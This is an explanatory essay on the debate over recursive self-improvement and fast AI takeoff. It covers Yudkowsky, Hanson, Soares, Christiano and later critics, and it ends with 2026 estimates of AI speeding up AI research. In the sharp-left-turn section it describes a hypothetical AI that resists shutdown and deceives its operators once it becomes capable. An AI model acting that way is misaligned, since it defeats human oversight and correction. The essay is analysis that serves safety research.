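# Nate Soares's "Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?" and the argument over sharp capability gains

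## Why MIRI wrote about self-improving AI, and how Soares defended it

*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* is an essay by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger that defends the attention the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had long given to AI that improves itself. Soares, who then ran MIRI, outlined the essay. His colleague Bensinger expanded the outline, and Soares edited the result and posted it on the forum LessWrong on 12 June 2022.

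The idea Soares defended is older than MIRI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process behind it, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. The second half of that definition matters most, because it excludes programs that improve without getting better at improving, such as a chess program that plays better after each night of practice.

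People now use the abbreviation RSI more broadly than MIRI's writers did. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a weblog on AI, defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors, though people may still do much of the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, instead imagined a "seed AI", a small program that its makers understand well and that can rewrite itself into a much more capable one. He used the word FOOM for the very fast rise that might follow, in which one AI improves itself far beyond human ability.

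### The number k

Whether self-improvement speeds up or dies out depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) borrowed the number k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes in a pile of uranium. In his simplified model of AI, k is the number of further improvements that each self-improvement makes possible.

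Suppose each improvement an AI makes leads to k more. Starting from one improvement, the total, including the first, is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k stays below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − k), which is 2 at k = 0.5 and 10 at k = 0.9. If k is above 1, the total grows without limit, though it may start slowly. At k = 1.1, the tenth round brings fewer than 3 new improvements and the fiftieth brings about 117.

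The sum leaves out how long each round takes, and Yudkowsky's own example shows why that matters. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought the first human-made pile to k = 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch the instruments for twenty-eight minutes and then shut it down. The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the breakdown of fission products. If k had reached 1.0006 on the prompt neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The AI that worried Yudkowsky is more like a pile running on prompt neutrons alone, because it would reinvest its gains at once by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other computers, without waiting for a new chip factory.

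Later work has put more weight on how long one trip round the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that growth cannot run to infinity in a finite time unless that interval shrinks rapidly towards zero. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further and doubts that k is a useful number, since even very weak systems can have a k above 1.

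Yudkowsky described an outcome for each range of k. If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". For instance, if returns grew only as the logarithm of effort, an AI that spent 1,000 units of work on itself would gain about 6.91 units, and after reinvesting them it would gain about 6.91 again. If k is barely above 1, there is "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the world economy and no single system matters much compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. If k is well above 1 and the rounds are quick, there is an intelligence explosion.

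He based his case for the explosion on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to find. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to speed up their neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent. He granted that this was a very simplified reading of the fossil record and presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

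### The debate with Hanson

Most of this thinking developed through an argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University. They exchanged a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected many people to invent many things over decades or centuries, with each invention helping with others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could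 help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding a few years later and never came to dominate any industry. Hanson concluded that a few key insights were not enough, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

Yudkowsky answered that human brains had taken over the world where Engelbart had failed, and he attributed the difference largely to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, his post of 1 December 2008, he concluded that a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or FOOM once turned on itself, and that steady progress at a human pace is the least likely result. He also compared humans with chimpanzees, whose brains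 seemed to him to differ from ours by a valuable change of design. As Yudkowsky later recalled it, Hanson replied that humans had made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge in culture. On that view, most of the power lies in what a whole society has learned, and a single clever machine in a laboratory starts with very little of that knowledge.

### Fast gains without self-improvement

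In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Unlike earlier versions, which had learned from expert games, it learned only by playing against itself. It used a single neural network to choose its moves, ran on four of Google's specialised chips and surpassed the best human players after three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence against Hanson, because DeepMind had made a stronger program without using any of the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries.

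His second lesson, which mattered more for what came later, was that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". In about two years, computer Go had gone from never having come near to beating a professional to being far beyond human play, because human engineers had found a better and simpler design. AlphaGo Zero falls outside RSI as MIRI used the term, because it never changed its own design or learning method. Its play against itself could still be called a kind of self-improvement, since a stronger player supplies harder practice games.

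The evidence has limits. Yudkowsky himself noted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple general tools with superhuman results on particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. The Go result undermines the idea that accumulated human knowledge protects a field from sudden gains, but it is much less relevant to whether such gains would happen in every field at once.

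By 2021, the lesson had led to a criticism of MIRI: if fast gains come without RSI, why had the institute written so much about it? Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised this with Yudkowsky in a typed conversation they published that year. He said the early writings had "focused too much on a very powerful abstraction" and too little on how such abstractions get messier in contact with the real world.

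Yudkowsky accepted that he had made a mistake but described it differently. He compared himself to a company founder who worries about serving a million users and then fails because he cannot hire programmers. The founder's theory of large user numbers may be sound, but the situation it describes never arose. Similarly, he said, getting real progress by applying 10,000 specialised chips to a problem is a way to powerful AI that bypasses RSI without refuting the theory behind it. He said he had made "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter", and he partly blamed his audience. So many readers had readily agreed with Hanson that he concentrated on the strongest answer to Hanson and overlooked duller ways in which Hanson could be wrong. He added that he had always presented RSI as the way an already capable AI would go much further, never as the route to human-level generality. He still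 held that a sufficiently smart AI that escapes control will FOOM.

The distinction seemed mainly semantic to Ngo at first, but he then found a sharper objection. Anyone who uses an argument to forecast what will matter also assumes, usually without saying so, that nothing else will come along and make the argument less relevant. If that assumption is counted as part of the argument, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect one. Yudkowsky replied "Sure", and said that people should learn to state such premises explicitly. Ngo had the better argument about forecasting, because a reader in 2008 who took the emphasis on RSI as a guide to what would happen first would have been wrong, even if the reasoning about RSI was sound.

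### Soares and Bensinger's defence

Soares wrote the 2022 essay because he had encountered versions of Ngo's criticism three times in a short while, and he warned readers that the essay's tone felt defensive to him. He and Bensinger write that when Soares joined the field in 2013 or 2014, the common views were that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was impossible, that it could not exceed humans by much, or that it would turn out good by default. They say MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute stressed RSI because they were writing against those views. They give the same reason for the stress on orthogonality and instrumental convergence, two ideas that many researchers now find obvious. Orthogonality means that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and instrumental convergence means that very different goals give an agent similar reasons to seek resources and protect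 itself.

Soares and Bensinger have some sympathy with the view that MIRI should have ignored people who missed the obvious and written for the better-informed critics to come. But they argue that what counts as obvious varies from person to person, and that these points may seem obvious today because somebody once argued for them. They also doubt that everyone in machine learning has accepted the points even now, and name David Silver of DeepMind as someone who probably has not.

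They name two opponents on RSI in particular. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, to continue at its usual pace even after AGI could help with AI research. RSI is a natural answer to him, because if the researchers themselves become faster and cleverer, there is little reason to expect chips to keep improving at the old rate. The other opponent is Hanson, whom they credit with the view that the power is in the culture and that superintelligences could not outstrip the rest of humanity. This summary is too short to be fair to him. Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes a 1998 model of Hanson's in which the world economy doubles every few months once computers can run copies of human brains. Hanson expected enormous change, but he did not expect it to be confined to one project.

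Soares and Bensinger write that the conclusion that mattered against such opponents was that "sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve to heights that leave humans in the dust", not "expect seed AI". They hold that this is still true and that RSI is a correct argument for it. Their "big update" over the following decade was that people might "fumble their way to AGI" that can do drastic things before it does much to improve itself. A complicated, badly organised mind might work out how to build lethal nanotechnology before it works out how to rebuild its own workings. They still think it plausible that the first general reasoners will get a large boost from studying their own design, so RSI may still play an early role. But in their view the danger no longer depends on this, and in the comments Soares told Christiano that RSI was not the crux of their disagreement.

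Soares calls RSI "a super conservative argument that has been vindicated in its conservatism". They mean that MIRI used it to support a modest claim, that AI could go far beyond humans, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, then did so without RSI. AlphaZero does strengthen the modest claim, at least for board games, but not the case for the mechanism. No result in Go shows whether k is above 1 for an AI working on its own code, a question Yudkowsky had left open in 2013. A commenter on the essay made the same complaint, that a FOOM needs non-diminishing returns on reinvested intelligence, which nobody had established. Calling RSI a correct argument for rapid improvement therefore depends on a claim about those returns for which the essay gives no new evidence.

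Soares and Bensinger accept one criticism outright, that MIRI's staff were slow to see how far deep learning might go. They explain that in 2003 neither deep learning nor much else worked, so it was reasonable to suppose that progress would require an understanding of intelligence. Whoever had that understanding could build something small and clean and leave the rest of the work to it. Yudkowsky gave that outcome substantial probability. Engineers then found brute-force methods that produced a lot of intelligence but very little understanding. The essay credits Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, with seeing this earlier and making narrow predictions that came true. Soares recalls that at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 he put the chance of deep learning "going all the way" at 10 to 40 per cent, and says that he and Yudkowsky changed their views more than many of their peers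 after AlphaGo. He also asks critics to find out what MIRI predicts before they announce that a result has refuted it. For example, he says nobody at MIRI was surprised that the language model GPT-3 could give the approved answers to simple ethical questions.

### The seed AI that the institute meant to build

A reviewer on LessWrong objected that the historical part of this defence left out a highly relevant fact. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had intended to build a seed AI. In about 2006 the institute said on its website that it was "seeking funding to begin our long-term project to create recursively self-improving AI". In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky jokingly called his employer the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". He said that he and his colleagues tended to picture the future as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he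 said he had stolen. In this picture, a small team has some deep insights, adds them to what other scientists have published, and works in the basement for a while. It comes up with an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and the intelligence explosion follows. The reviewer concluded that MIRI's people talked about RSI at least partly because they were planning to make it happen.

The two accounts agree more than the tone of the objection suggests. Soares and Bensinger say that seed AI was Yudkowsky's "top guess" before the deep learning revolution. They add in a footnote that he expected systems that were small and clean compared with the opaque ones deep learning produces. They deny only that this guess was the main source of the talk about RSI around 2008. Soares also admits that he was not there then.

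They leave out the plan to build AGI. Neither a top guess about how others might reach it nor a wish to rebut Kurzweil explains asking donors to fund the project. The 2011 talk also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's statement ten years later that RSI was never his route to human-level generality. The two do not flatly contradict each other, because the basement team has to make its AI fairly smart before the explosion starts. But in the 2011 picture self-improvement plainly comes next, without anything like the long period in which powerful AI was widely sold but did not rewrite itself.

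The 2008 debate, on the other hand, supports Soares. Hanson set its terms by asking why a small team of AI minds should succeed where Engelbart's team had failed, and anyone answering him had to write about feedback loops. Both motives were probably at work, but the published record cannot settle how much each contributed to MIRI's emphasis on self-improvement. The answer matters for how far to trust MIRI's forecasts, though not for whether a sufficiently smart AI would improve rapidly. If seed AI was the institute's central expectation as well as its answer to sceptics, the arrival of deep learning counts as a larger forecasting error than Soares allows.

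## The threshold argument and the sharp left turn

In a long comment under Soares and Bensinger's essay, Christiano took them to believe that everything depends on k rising above 1. Soares replied that he did expect something far from business as usual, but that recursive self-improvement was not "a crux for me", and he explained what had replaced it in his forecast.

He based this expectation on human evolution. Natural selection pushed our ancestors past some threshold, and after that a process other than natural selection or RSI produced much of the further gain. Soares thinks that such shocks can happen again and that RSI would make them larger.

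For Soares, the threshold that matters is whichever comes first. It could be the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, or the one at which a particular mind becomes able to improve itself. He thought it might more realistically be one that nobody can foresee.

Whether an AI learns to improve itself before or after it gains other abilities depends on its design. A seed AI might learn to improve itself before it could do much else. A modern neural network is a huge collection of numbers adjusted by training, and such an AI would have as much trouble understanding its own workings as its makers do. Soares therefore thought that RSI might not matter until after the most dangerous period, though his median guess was that some self-modification would still play a part.

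He also made a concession that isn't in the essay. He guessed that he, Yudkowsky or both had in the past conflated the threshold for RSI with other critical thresholds, and he apologised for the confusion. This supports Ngo's complaint that MIRI had relied too heavily on one abstraction.

Having several thresholds makes the forecast more robust but harder to test. Deep learning made one of them less likely to come first, but it did not count against the others, including some that nobody can describe. The formulation also doesn't show that AI faces any such threshold. Christiano asked whether anything in machine learning looked like one, or whether the argument rested entirely on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans.

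### Reasons to expect thresholds

A reply in the thread gave several reasons, some of which reappear in Bensinger's 2023 MIRI post *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Scientific insight often comes in sudden steps, when many separate facts begin to make sense together. Starting a new field or inventing a new technology is also closer to all-or-nothing than improving an old one. One discovery often leads to the next, and RSI is only the most obvious example of such a chain.

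The most important reason is that human intelligence is general. People do astrophysics and economics with the same brain, not with a separate mental module evolved for each. None of the sciences existed while that brain was evolving, and they then appeared within a few decades or centuries of one another. An AI that can do one science as well as people can should therefore have the machinery for the rest. It would cross many thresholds at about the same time, and the combined effect could be enormous even if no single threshold mattered much.

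Bensinger's post for MIRI also argues that an AI would stay at the human level only briefly. Greater speed, better mathematics and more hardware might each be enough to put it ahead, so it would stay level with people for long only if it lacked every such advantage.

These reasons support generality better than suddenness. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone did physics or economics. The brain made those sciences possible, but something else, presumably accumulated knowledge, determined when they appeared. They then developed over a few centuries, which is sudden only by the standards of evolution, and even a field that begins all at once may take decades to become useful.

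Another commenter did offer evidence from machine learning. As language models grow, their overall skill at predicting text improves smoothly, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. A model might go straight from having no useful ideas about how to combine two research fields to having five. Christiano doubted that this would cause a sudden jump in research progress. He expected AI to make such improvements slightly faster than people do before it made them radically faster.

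### The sharp left turn

On 15 June 2022, three days after the essay on RSI, Soares published *A central AI alignment problem*, which gave the threshold argument its best-known form. He predicted that some team would eventually build an AI whose abilities generalise, meaning they keep working far outside the situations it met in training. The AI would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less single-handedly. It would not need practice at its greatest feats, just as humanity reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineers. At the same moment, its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the aims its makers intended, would prove shallow and fail to generalise. Soares called this the "sharp left turn".

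Soares distinguishes the sharp left turn from RSI in a footnote. He wrote that self-improvement is "one way to take a sharp left turn", but that humans surpassed the other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds. He used the term to mean something more like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous".

Soares's explanation relies on a difference between learning to think well and acquiring a goal. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and workable plans, much as the same arithmetic applies to apples and to money. Soares compares good reasoning to a well that many kinds of training slide into. In Yudkowsky's version, a wrong belief leads to failed predictions, and training then corrects the belief. Nothing comparable pushes an AI toward a particular goal. Two AIs can reason equally well in pursuit of different goals, and an AI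 with a slightly wrong goal can score perfectly in training if that goal and the intended one call for the same actions there.

Soares also expects an AI's existing alignment to break as the AI becomes more capable. An AI can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever the goal is, if nobody switches it off. Once it plans well enough to take this into account, a trained habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with pursuing its goal, and Soares expects the AI to abandon the habit.

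He illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in many video games and simulated worlds. The AI pursues objectives that its operators describe in English. It allows certain characters to remove it from a game, which the company treats as practice for being shut down. It learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and it answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy.

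Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and this lesson carries over because an accurate view of risk helps with almost any goal. The training to accept shutdown does not carry over, and the AI starts to resist shutdown and to deceive people when that is useful.

On this account, OpenMind's good results before the turn were never strong evidence of safety. Soares admitted that this looks unfalsifiable, and that people who are sceptical now are likely to remain so until it is too late. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, though he could not say in advance which ones. He acknowledged that he was summarising his position rather than arguing for it.

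A commenter on the post identified one step that needs an argument. Even if good science and the consistent pursuit of goals share a simple logical structure, an AI might become a superb scientist long before it pursued any goal consistently enough to resist shutdown. Similarly, matter and energy are equivalent in physics, but people who control vast amounts of energy still can't turn much of it into matter.

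The post claims that AI ability will jump and that alignment will fail when it does. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. A jump would be much less dangerous if the AI kept the goals its makers intended. Alignment could also fail if ability rose gradually, though people would then have more chances to notice small failures first. Soares uses human evolution as evidence for both claims.

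### Human evolution as evidence for a jump

Soares calls evolution the one real example of intelligence being developed. Humans using machines far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity, and each of those records rose sharply after this one species arrived. His critics mostly accept that this was unusual, but disagree about the cause and whether it could happen again with AI.

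Ngo gave a rival explanation in a September 2021 document, which he and Yudkowsky published with their colleagues' comments. Developing a claim of Christiano's, he argued that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, because a talent for technology is of little use to an animal without a culture that accumulates. He thought a major change in the underlying method of thought was unlikely, since human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two lineages separated fairly recently. He pointed instead to bigger brains, small changes that make human infants attend to language and imitate others, and the rich culture in which they grow up. AI developers train their systems on human culture from the start, so Ngo concluded that later systems could not make a large gain by acquiring it.

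The researcher Carl Shulman commented that other skills might also produce jumps, such as making fewer mistakes in a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about once in 23,000 attempts, but at 99.9% it will finish more than one attempt in three. The change is less dramatic if the AI can catch its own mistakes. Still, a modest improvement in accuracy can turn a nearly useless system into a useful one, even if the system already has all of human culture to draw on.

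Yudkowsky answered that he had a more detailed picture than Ngo supposed, but that the world would not benefit if he won the debate by listing what existing systems lacked. That may be a good reason to withhold the details, but it means outsiders can't weigh his picture against Ngo's explanation.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates how much faster culture can advance than evolution. If a brain makes two learning updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution takes to produce one new generation. Pope argues that in other animals, all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Once humans could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it, culture could advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

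On this view, the human jump came from using a vast amount of learning that had previously gone to waste. AI developers have no such reserve, according to Pope, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small learners that are then deleted. He compares taking lessons from evolution to a car maker studying the crashes of a rival that fitted landmines as hubcaps. Pope still thinks AI could advance quickly, either by contributing to AI research or by seeking out its own training data. But he expects smaller jumps than the human one, from processes that people can study in existing systems.

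Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, doubts that the ability to pass on learning set off the human jump. Animals could already pass on what they learned, including by imitation. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond in a similar way whether the monkey performs an action or watches another perform it. Something else may therefore have set off the jump. One possibility is that evolution happened to produce something like a short piece of code that made much else possible, which could happen abruptly. Kulveit says only that nobody understands the event well enough to rule this out, and he is also sceptical of people who draw strong conclusions about jumps from the human case.

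He adds that AI also has obvious waste. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, the model had lost it by the next conversation. This closely resembles the loss of learning at death, which Pope considers unique to evolution.

Pope had concluded that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and it does not apply to AI, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. Pope's inference seems sound for this single case, since there is little reason to expect an effect without its cause. But it requires us to know the cause, and Kulveit objects that we do not.

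In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but finds Pope's account of culture incomplete. Besides passing ideas on, people judge which ones make sense and build on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data or proof-checking software. An AI able to do this in every field could go far beyond existing human knowledge. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons this way with essentially the same brain, so Byrnes treats the process as separate from both RSI and building larger models.

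In early 2025 Byrnes judged that released AI systems could not yet do this to any significant degree. Success in mathematics is weak evidence of this ability, because software can check every step of a formal proof, while economics and philosophy have no such check. He expects the change to happen more gradually than in a single training run, and suggests it might take a couple of years. His argument supports part of Soares's first claim, because it explains how a mind could become far more capable without redesigning itself. However, the change took humans 100,000 years, which is little guide to how long it would take in AI.

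### Whether the goals carry over

For the second claim, Soares compares training with natural selection for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes, both directly and through relatives. Selection gave apes appetites for food and sex but no understanding of fitness. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they kept those appetites rather than adopting fitness as their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Similarly, Soares expects AI to keep whatever motives its training happens to produce.

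One objection is that humans have been extremely successful by the measure of genetic fitness. There are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Byrnes discusses versions of this argument by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, but points out that birth rates in most countries are below replacement and that nobody spends their life savings on the chance to be a sperm donor.

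Byrnes considers evolution a poor model of AI training, so he replaces it with an imaginary designer, Ev, who wants humans to have high genetic fitness. She designs their brains 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa until they behave as she hopes, and then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds contraception, video games and drugs that suppress appetite. Byrnes leaves readers to decide whether she is pleased, because she is fictional and many different goals could have led her to the same design. But she would certainly be surprised, because her tests could not cover choices that people had not yet invented. A developer who tests an AI before release has the same problem.

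Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because developers can shape training deliberately. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that if people had bred humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, those traits would quite likely hold across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme with care, the programme might break down only far beyond present human abilities. He also sees no need for a leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training an AI as it becomes more capable.

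Soares grants that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did, but he does not explain in the post why current proposals fall short. Christiano's comparison depends on the pace of progress. A breeder can correct each generation before producing the next, but only if each step is small enough for the breeder to judge the result. So although the two claims are logically separate, a large enough jump would remove one of the main reasons to expect alignment to hold.

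Pope rejects the comparison because people alive today learned their values in the modern world, rather than learning them in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. They are new learners with different training. As evidence from machine learning, he lists eight alignment techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and eleven recent advances in capability. He expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, and he proposes that researchers test the pairs. The tests would be worth doing, but a good result would not decide between him and Soares, who also expects alignment methods to look increasingly successful before the turn. Pope is less confident about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the feedback could carry them away from human values.

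Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge go further and argue that alignment should generalise better than capabilities. As Byrnes summarises their case, people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still object to one. If developers can give an AI human preferences, those preferences can therefore cover things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes replies that the AI must also keep those preferences as it develops new ideas and discovers new options. He regards this as an open problem, "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".

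Developers have a clear advantage over Ev, who was absent for 100,000 years, because they can supervise an AI while it works and restate their preferences after each discovery. Byrnes thinks many optimists are relying on this supervision, because it is how people use AI now, but he expects developers eventually to build systems that no longer need human judgement at each step. He also warns against counting on AI to replace human alignment researchers before then, since an AI able to do that would already be the kind that needs aligning.

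## Christiano's gradualist reply and how the forecasts have fared

Soares made his remarks about thresholds in reply to a comment in which Christiano described two pictures of how AI might come to improve AI. Christiano held the gradual picture himself. He attributed the runaway picture to Soares and Yudkowsky, and said his impression of it came mostly from Yudkowsky's older writing. In the table, k is again the number of further improvements each self-improvement makes possible.

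| | Gradual picture | Runaway picture |
|---|---|---|
| AI research compared with other work | It is one human job among many, and AI surpasses people at it at about the same time as at the others | AI learns to improve itself while people still do most research, in a world much like today's |
| Early stage | AI takes over parts of the research, and people still add value in the rest | AI improves some parts of its design but gets diminishing returns, because it still depends on parts that people designed |
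| Source of the acceleration | Automation spreads through the research over years rather than decades | A single innovation may push k above 1, and progress then accelerates without human help |
| Use by other firms | Firms can share the improvements, as they do in AI research now | Firms cannot share them, because they look so unlike ordinary research |

Christiano guessed that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, and he gave that range a 50% chance of being right. AI would therefore already be doing remarkable things in other fields by the time it was very good at improving itself.

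Christiano asked why anyone should expect AI to be so much better at AI research than at other work. Yudkowsky's older answer was that people have no "codic cortex", a brain region specialized for code as the visual cortex is for sight, and so program badly for their level of intelligence. Christiano replied that real coding systems had learned to program in much the same style as people, with the same tools, and seemed likely to reach human level at about the same time as AI in other fields.

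Soares did not fully accept the picture Christiano attributed to him, because he expected a jump at whichever threshold came first. Evidence against a runaway at k = 1 therefore counts more against MIRI's early writing than against Soares's 2022 position.

### How long each round takes

Even very weak systems can have k above 1, so Christiano cares about how long a system takes to make an improvement and how large the improvement is.

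Suppose two systems both have k = 2, so each round brings twice as many improvements as the one before. Ten rounds after its first improvement, each makes 1,024 improvements per round. A system whose rounds take a week gets there in ten weeks, before most governments could pass a law about it, while one whose rounds take a year needs ten years, and competitors, regulators and safety researchers can respond to each round.

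In the gradual picture, k passes 1 long before anything dramatic happens. Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that AI smart enough to improve itself "is not a crucial threshold", because AI will gradually get better at improving itself. He therefore thought people could forecast the speed of the transition from the pace of progress under human researchers.

This is a good reason to stop treating k = 1 as the moment of danger, but it does not show that the rounds will stay long. If AI replaced the slowest human steps in research, a round might shrink from a year to a few weeks, and the result would look much like the runaway picture even if k never changed.

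### Gradual progress can still be fast

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades. In a separate LessWrong discussion, he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, in which no four-year doubling comes first. He gave a 10 to 20% chance to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. He thought a takeoff within weeks, or by a small team, was very unlikely.

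He also expected it to take years rather than decades to get from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world, with "a real chance that it's months". His forecast was about the performance of AI systems, and he said explicitly that he was not predicting that the risk would emerge gradually.

Christiano's main reason for expecting smooth progress is that many people work on AI. When a field is small, one group can surprise everyone, but a large field uses up its easy gains quickly. A commenter objected that this depends on how the field is defined. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Christiano answered that a new technology is usually worse than the old one at first. In an important field, people notice it and invest before it catches up, so observers can see two smooth curves approaching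 each other. He made an exception for private projects, which may look like sudden breaks to outsiders who didn't see the earlier stages.

Yudkowsky disputed a different step in a published 2021 exchange with Christiano. Christiano had argued that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly powerful one and will already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a predecessor but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. For example, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. He also thought regulation would keep early AI from changing the economy much. He expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, so normal economic growth before then would not be evidence against his view.

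### The forecasts from 2022

Christiano offered to put numbers on his expectations for the next five years, a period that ends in June 2027. He made these forecasts in the comment:

- AI will generally become more useful in a continuous way, with fairly smooth trends in most economically important areas.
- AI that improves AI will do programming and machine-learning research much as people do, in small steps and with a lot of human oversight.
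- When AI doubles the pace of AI research, technically similar systems will produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median was about $1 trillion.
- The most powerful systems will come from large laboratories that spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power. A new idea might make an impressive result 2 or perhaps 10 times cheaper to compute, rather than 100 times.
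- There is a 50% chance that a reasonable person looking back will credit most of the progress to scaling and similar steady work. This includes larger networks, better training data, incremental design changes and better ways of combining many models into teams.

Soares was reluctant to make broad forecasts of this kind and preferred to hear about a particular experiment and predict its result. But he said he doubted that language models could "get to full-auto programming or engineering". He would be surprised if tools like Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter by themselves.

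Soares conceded that Christiano's forecasts did slightly better than his every day, because Christiano predicted each next small step more confidently, while Soares thought language models might stop improving at any time. Christiano complained that nothing seemed able to contradict Soares's model "until the end of days". The programming forecast partly answers that complaint, because it can be tested before any catastrophe.

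### The speed-up in AI research

The most detailed evidence on the pace of AI research comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes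 other companies' models.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, infers from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the group's model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4%.

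Christiano had proposed measuring the pace of research by how quickly AI improves on standard benchmarks, which is close to what METR did. By that measure, AI has nearly met his condition of doubling the pace of research at one company, but the estimate is so uncertain that the condition may already be met or may still be some way off.

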